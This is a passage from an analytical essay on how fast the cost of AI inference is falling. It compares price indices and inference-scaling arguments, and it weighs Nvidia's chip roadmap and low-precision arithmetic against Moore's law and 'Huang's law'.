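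Picking the cheapest model can't explain the whole gap. In Zhu's own data, the lowest price for at least the median capability of January 2025 fell only 0.46 a year in logs, and the lowest price for at least the level that marked the top quarter of models that month fell 0.84. The different periods don't explain much either. An OECD index that Zhu cites, which also covers other kinds of AI such as image models, fell 0.88 a year in logs between March 2023 and January 2025, when the lowest prices were falling very quickly.

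| What is priced | Yearly fall in log price | Annual factor | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, same models over time | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.2 |
| Token, cheapest model above the median of January 2025 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 1.3 |
| Token, whole market at constant capability (main estimate) | 0.51 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Token, cheapest model above the top-quarter level | 0.84 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
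| OECD index, 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Question, cheapest model at a given score (Roodman) | 2.56 | 13 | 7.4 |

The level of performance probably matters more. By January 2025, 14 models were above Zhu's lower threshold, so the steepest price cuts at that level may have already happened. Roodman's average includes scores that models had only just reached, and the cost of achieving those scores initially fell 75-fold a year. Roodman also measured the cost per question, which reflects savings from using fewer tokens.

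A lowest-price measure can also select models whose scores overstate their ability. Among dozens of cheap models, the first to reach a given score may have done so through luck or training aimed at the test. Denain warns that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall. Zhu's scale combines many tests, so a single inflated score affects it less.

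### Do investors pay part of the bill?

AI companies have raised large sums, and critics suspect that investors are paying part of the customers' bills. Tunguz (2026) argues in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that OpenAI seemed to subsidize its flagship model for a while before raising the price again. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets developers' simple per-token prices as a sign that providers put growth ahead of short-term profit. If companies sell below cost, part of the measured fall in prices doesn't reflect technical progress and could reverse.

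But a subsidy can't easily produce a long, steep decline, because it would have to keep growing. Suppose prices fell 13-fold a year for three years, while every seller went from charging the full cost of an answer to charging half of it. Prices would have fallen about 2,200-fold, and the subsidy would account for a factor of 2. The cost would still have fallen about tenfold a year.

The accounts that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, suggest that any subsidy is small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is less than its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

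Anthropic's profit margin depends on which costs one counts. Its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 11%, but adjusted figures leave out some costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a far higher margin, which must exclude large costs that count against operating profit.

One company's accounts are weak evidence about other developers, whose cheap models often set the lowest price. Open-weight models are better evidence because competition should keep their prices near cost. Gundlach and colleagues still found that prices for the best open-weight models fell more than fourfold a year. Subsidies also would not easily explain why closed models cost about ten times as much as comparable open ones.

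Prices could still change if demand slows. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count, while its customers are free to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown would therefore reduce its margins. Anthropic might then raise prices to cover its fixed costs or cut them to fill idle machines.

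### Paying for longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that AI is getting cheaper in the way that matters for new abilities. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that reasoning models owe most of their improvement to longer thinking, which adds a cost to every use. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers.

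Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model had gone through more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens it used and estimated what it would score with only as many tokens as the earlier model. He attributed any improvement at that token count to better training, and the rest to longer thinking.

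| Benchmark | Gain at the same number of tokens (points) | Further gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| AIME (practice version) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer thinking used up to 30 times as many tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the exact shares depend on fitting a straight line to scores that can't go above 100%. Ord also fitted curves and still found that longer thinking contributed more.

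Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, expects running costs to keep rising. In OpenAI's results for its o1 model, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. Matching the gain from thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times as much computing for training, since it would have to grow 100-fold twice. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical, so most further gains from this approach will need more tokens.

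Denain accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but doubts they stay that way. By his rough estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about 18 to 25 months. He adds that Ord's figure of 10,000 relies on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods may already have improved the returns. He concedes that the fall in cost may slow, because models below a certain size may never make good general-purpose agents.

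A company that automates the same task year after year can expect its bill to fall, as Denain argues, but one that keeps moving to the newest model for harder work may keep paying for longer thinking, as Ord fears.

Harder work may also be worth more. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent's cost should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same job. If an agent once did one-hour jobs for $5 and now does ten-hour jobs for $50, its cost per job has risen tenfold, but it is just as competitive with human workers as before. It would become less competitive only if its cost grew faster than the length of the job. Ord suspects this may be happening with AI agents, according to a summary of his work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

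## Can chips keep up this pace?

Nvidia probably can't repeat its last thousandfold gain with the methods that produced it. A chip maker can introduce tensor cores or 2:4 sparsity only once, and 4-bit numbers leave little precision to cut. Nvidia's plans for the next few years depend more on larger GPUs and larger racks, so it matters whether a forecast describes better chips or more of them.

### How few bits can a number have?

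Reducing numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, which give a factor of 4 if each doubles throughput. Going from 4 bits to the minimum of 1 takes two more and could give another factor of 4 at most.

A one-bit number has only two possible values, such as +1 and −1, so any finer detail has to come from the scale that a group of numbers shares. Those scales also take up memory. NVFP4 uses half a bit per number for them, so with the same scales, one-bit numbers would take 1.5 bits each instead of 4.5, cutting memory use threefold rather than fourfold.

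Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, a parameter with P bits is worth 1 − e^(−P/γ) of a full-precision one. The table is again based on an illustrative γ = 2, and on the assumption that each halving of P lets a developer train twice as many parameters in the same time.

| Bits | Parameters for the same computing time | Worth of each | Effective parameters | Gain over 4 bits |
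|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | |
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.39 | 1.57 | 1.8 |

The fourfold gain in throughput shrinks to a factor of 1.8. The one-bit model would also need a third more memory than the 4-bit one, because it has four times as many parameters at 1.5 bits each. There may be no gain at all, since the training method in *QuEST* worked best at about 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that shorter numbers could keep bringing improvements.

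### What another thousandfold would take

The table below uses Dally's four factors for 2012 to 2022 to estimate chip gains over the next decade. The hopeful column assumes that one-bit numbers work perfectly and that models tolerate twice as much skipping of zeros. The cautious column assumes neither. Both assume that manufacturing contributes as much as it did before and that the last of the instruction overhead, about 11%, is removed.

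| Source | 2012–2022 | Next ten years, hopeful | Next ten years, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 1,000 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Still needed for a thousandfold gain | | 45 | about 360 |

Even the optimistic product is less than the 32-fold gain of Moore's law. Under Dally's energy rule, one-bit numbers would contribute a factor of 16 instead of 4. That would raise the product to 88, but a further 11-fold gain would still be needed.

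Adding dies could supply the missing factor of 45, but it would also raise power 45-fold, because extra dies don't reduce the energy per operation. A GPU with two dies today would need 90. Starting from the B300's 1,100 watts, it would draw about 50 kilowatts. A whole Blackwell rack uses 120 kilowatts, according to UniScribe's transcript of Huang's address to the Supercomputing 2024 conference.

### Where Nvidia expects to find more

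Dally is confident that Huang's law will continue. Merritt reports that Dally sees room for simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. Memory and communication look the most promising, because they limit the speed of many programs and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Nvidia also uses AI to design parts of its chips. In a statement quoted by The Chip Letter, Nvidia says the Hopper generation contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits and describes them as smaller and faster, but it doesn't give their effect on the whole chip.

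Another approach is to divide inference between different kinds of chips. Nvidia has licensed technology from the chip company Groq, whose processors keep a model's weights in very fast on-chip memory. In the March 2026 keynote, Huang said that Rubin GPUs would handle the prompt and the stored conversation, while Groq chips would handle much of the token generation. According to Nvidia's transcript, together they should reach around a thousand tokens per second, which a Rubin rack can't do alone.

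This speed requires many chips. Each Groq chip has 500 megabytes of memory, so a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fill about eight racks. Nvidia plans to add 4-bit arithmetic to the Groq chips in 2027, which would cut this to between four and five racks if their memory stays the same size. Huang advised adding the chips to only about a quarter of a data center, and only if customers will pay more for fast tokens.

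He also saw "a factor of two" to be gained from the power that AI data centers waste. Recovering that power would be useful, but each site could do so only once.

### The roadmap after Rubin

Nvidia promises a new architecture every year. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* describes plans for Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The table shows peak dense 4-bit throughput in quadrillions of operations per second. The Rubin Ultra figure is based on the assumption that doubling the number of dies doubles dense throughput.

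| GPU | Year | Dies per GPU | Throughput per die | Throughput per GPU | GPUs per rack | Throughput per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 72 | 720 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 72 | 1,080 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 17.5 | 35 | 72 | 2,520 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 4 | 17.5 | 70 | 144 | 10,080 |

From B200 to Rubin, each die became 3.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic in two years, well ahead of Moore's law. But 16-bit throughput rose about 1.8-fold, from 2,250 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion. The remaining factor of about 2 comes from a shift toward 4-bit arithmetic, which is now almost nine times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the same GPU, up from 4.4 times on the B200. Nvidia can't continue this shift to lower precision indefinitely.

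Throughput per rack rises fourfold from Rubin to Rubin Ultra with no gain per die, entirely because each GPU has twice as many dies and each rack has twice as many GPUs. Memory would fall further behind, because Rubin Ultra's arithmetic throughput doubles while its memory bandwidth should rise to 32 terabytes per second, less than twice Rubin's. The Next Platform calculates that the planned memory could run twice as fast and suspects that Nvidia is limiting its speed to save power and reduce heat.

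The larger rack, called Kyber, may also be late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis, which blames problems with the large circuit board that replaces the rack's cables. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but Huang didn't address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). If Rubin Ultra has to use the current 72-GPU rack, the gain per rack in 2027 would fall from fourfold to twofold.

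Nvidia has announced that Feynman will have stacked dies and custom memory, but it has not announced a speed. The Next Platform expects at least eight dies per GPU. It also expects Nvidia to adopt new printing machines that can expose only 429 square millimeters at a time instead of 858, so eight of the new dies would cover the same area as Rubin Ultra's four. Any extra circuits would have to come from finer manufacturing or from the stacking.

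Nvidia also plans to link up to 1,152 Feynman GPUs on one fast network, 16 times as many as in today's rack. Linking more GPUs can make each one more productive, though the larger total is not in itself a technical gain, because a customer has to buy all of them. On DeepSeek R1, moving from 8 linked GPUs to 72 raised output per GPU 3.3-fold. Further gains of this kind depend on models large enough to need so many GPUs.

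### Huang's next millionfold

On a call with investors in February 2023, Huang said he hoped to "accelerate AI by another million x" over the next ten years, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He listed new chips, links between chips, whole systems, operating systems, algorithms and AI models among the means. PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* says it isn't clear how anyone would measure the result.

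A millionfold gain in ten years is fourfold a year, or four times the speed of Moore's law. On the same call, Huang said Nvidia and its partners had already achieved a millionfold speed-up over the previous decade, compared with 100-fold from Moore's law "in its best days". According to Insider Monkey, he added that work which once took a couple of months now took about ten days. That is only a sixfold gain, presumably because the models had grown enormously in the meantime.

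Huang later repeated that AI had advanced a millionfold in ten years, but he didn't say what had advanced. Tom's Hardware's *In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times* compares his figure with Nvidia's claim that inference on a B200 is 20,000 times as fast as on a P100. Even by Huang's count, peak throughput rose only about a thousandfold between those two chips.

Huang's forecast has also changed. In 2024 he predicted that the "computational capabilities" of AI systems would grow a millionfold in about ten years, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, an account from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. At Supercomputing 2024 he said the industry was on course to scale its computing power fourfold a year. That growth comes partly from buying more hardware. The next table shows how many more GPUs the industry would need after ten years, depending on how fast performance per GPU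 improves.

| Growth in throughput per GPU | Annual factor | Gain per GPU in ten years | Growth needed in the number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's thousandfold decade | 2.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dense 16-bit trend, 2007–2025 | 1.62 | 124 | about 8,000 |
| Best dense 16-bit GPU since 2017 | 1.43 | 36 | about 28,000 |

Even at Nvidia's own rate, buyers would need a thousand times as many GPUs. In 2024, xAI built its Colossus supercomputer with 100,000 of them. A thousand times as many would be 100 million, which would draw 110 gigawatts at 1,100 watts each.

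The 2023 version is easier to believe because it includes gains from better algorithms. If algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, they alone would contribute a 59,000-fold improvement in ten years. Chips would then need to improve only 17-fold, about half of what Moore's law would give. It is uncertain whether algorithms can keep improving that fast for ten years, especially since prices fall more slowly once a level of performance is no longer new.

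### Is it a law at all?

In 2020, Joel Hruska argued on the technology site ExtremeTech that Huang's law doesn't exist. In the passages The Chip Letter quotes, he objected that GPU progress can't be independent of Moore's law, that eight years of data was too little, and that chip makers had been "picking low-hanging fruit". Steve Roddy, an executive at the chip designer Arm, thought at the time that the trend could end within a decade.

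The Chip Letter replies that GPUs depend only partly on Moore's law and that the record now covers eleven years. But it concedes that the easy gains are largely gone. It proposes a weaker version of Huang's law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin.

Hruska suggested waiting until 2030 to see whether the trend still held. Six years in, the result depends on the numerical precision and on whether one measures per GPU or per die. Nvidia's best GPU in 2020, the A100, had a dense 8-bit peak of 624 trillion operations per second, and Rubin reaches 17,500 trillion. This is a gain of 28-fold per GPU and 14-fold per die, compared with 8-fold under Moore's law. At 16 bits, the gain is about 13-fold per GPU but only 6.4-fold per die, which is slower than Moore's law.

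The law's dependence on how progress is measured is a stronger objection than its short record. Huang moved from simulations on one GPU to peak throughput, and then to tokens from a whole site. A trend can look steady for a long time if its supporters can choose a new measure whenever progress on the old one slows.

Moore's law had some of the same faults, and it wasn't a law of nature either. Moore extrapolated ten years ahead from about six years of integrated circuits, and he later changed which chips he counted. The Chip Letter describes the law as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies organized their work to meet the predicted schedule. Better chips also enlarged the market, and the added revenue funded research into still better chips.

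Nvidia's roadmap similarly helps buyers plan. The Next Platform explains that they need to know what is coming so they can arrange money, land, power and cooling in time. But a promise to release something every year doesn't commit Nvidia to doubling its speed each time. Moore's law also coordinated many competing companies, while Huang's law is mainly one company's record and ambition.

Other technologies have improved faster than Moore's law without anyone calling their progress a law. A reader of The Chip Letter gives the example of disk storage, which did so for years because engineers could work on the magnetic material, heads, encoding and number of platters all at once. GPUs have benefited from a similar variety of improvements, including extra dies, which are much like extra platters in a disk drive.

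### Is Moore's law dead?

Huang declared Moore's law dead in September 2022, while defending the high prices of new graphics cards. A few days later, Intel's Pat Gelsinger replied that it was "alive and well". They defined the law differently. Huang meant getting more performance for the same money, a definition he used again in March 2026 when he said the law had "run out of steam". Gelsinger meant the number of transistors, which can keep rising even if each one no longer gets cheaper. Both also had commercial interests, since Intel makes chips and wants customers for its factories, while Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others.

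Gelsinger later estimated a doubling every three years, so "slowing" describes Moore's law better than "dead" or "well". Nvidia still relies on finer manufacturing. The Next Platform expects Rubin to use a 3-nanometer process and Feynman probably to use one of 2 nanometers or less. By Dally's accounting, the last decade's gain would have been at most 400-fold without better manufacturing. If manufacturing stopped improving now, even the hopeful estimate for the next decade would fall from 22-fold to about 9-fold.
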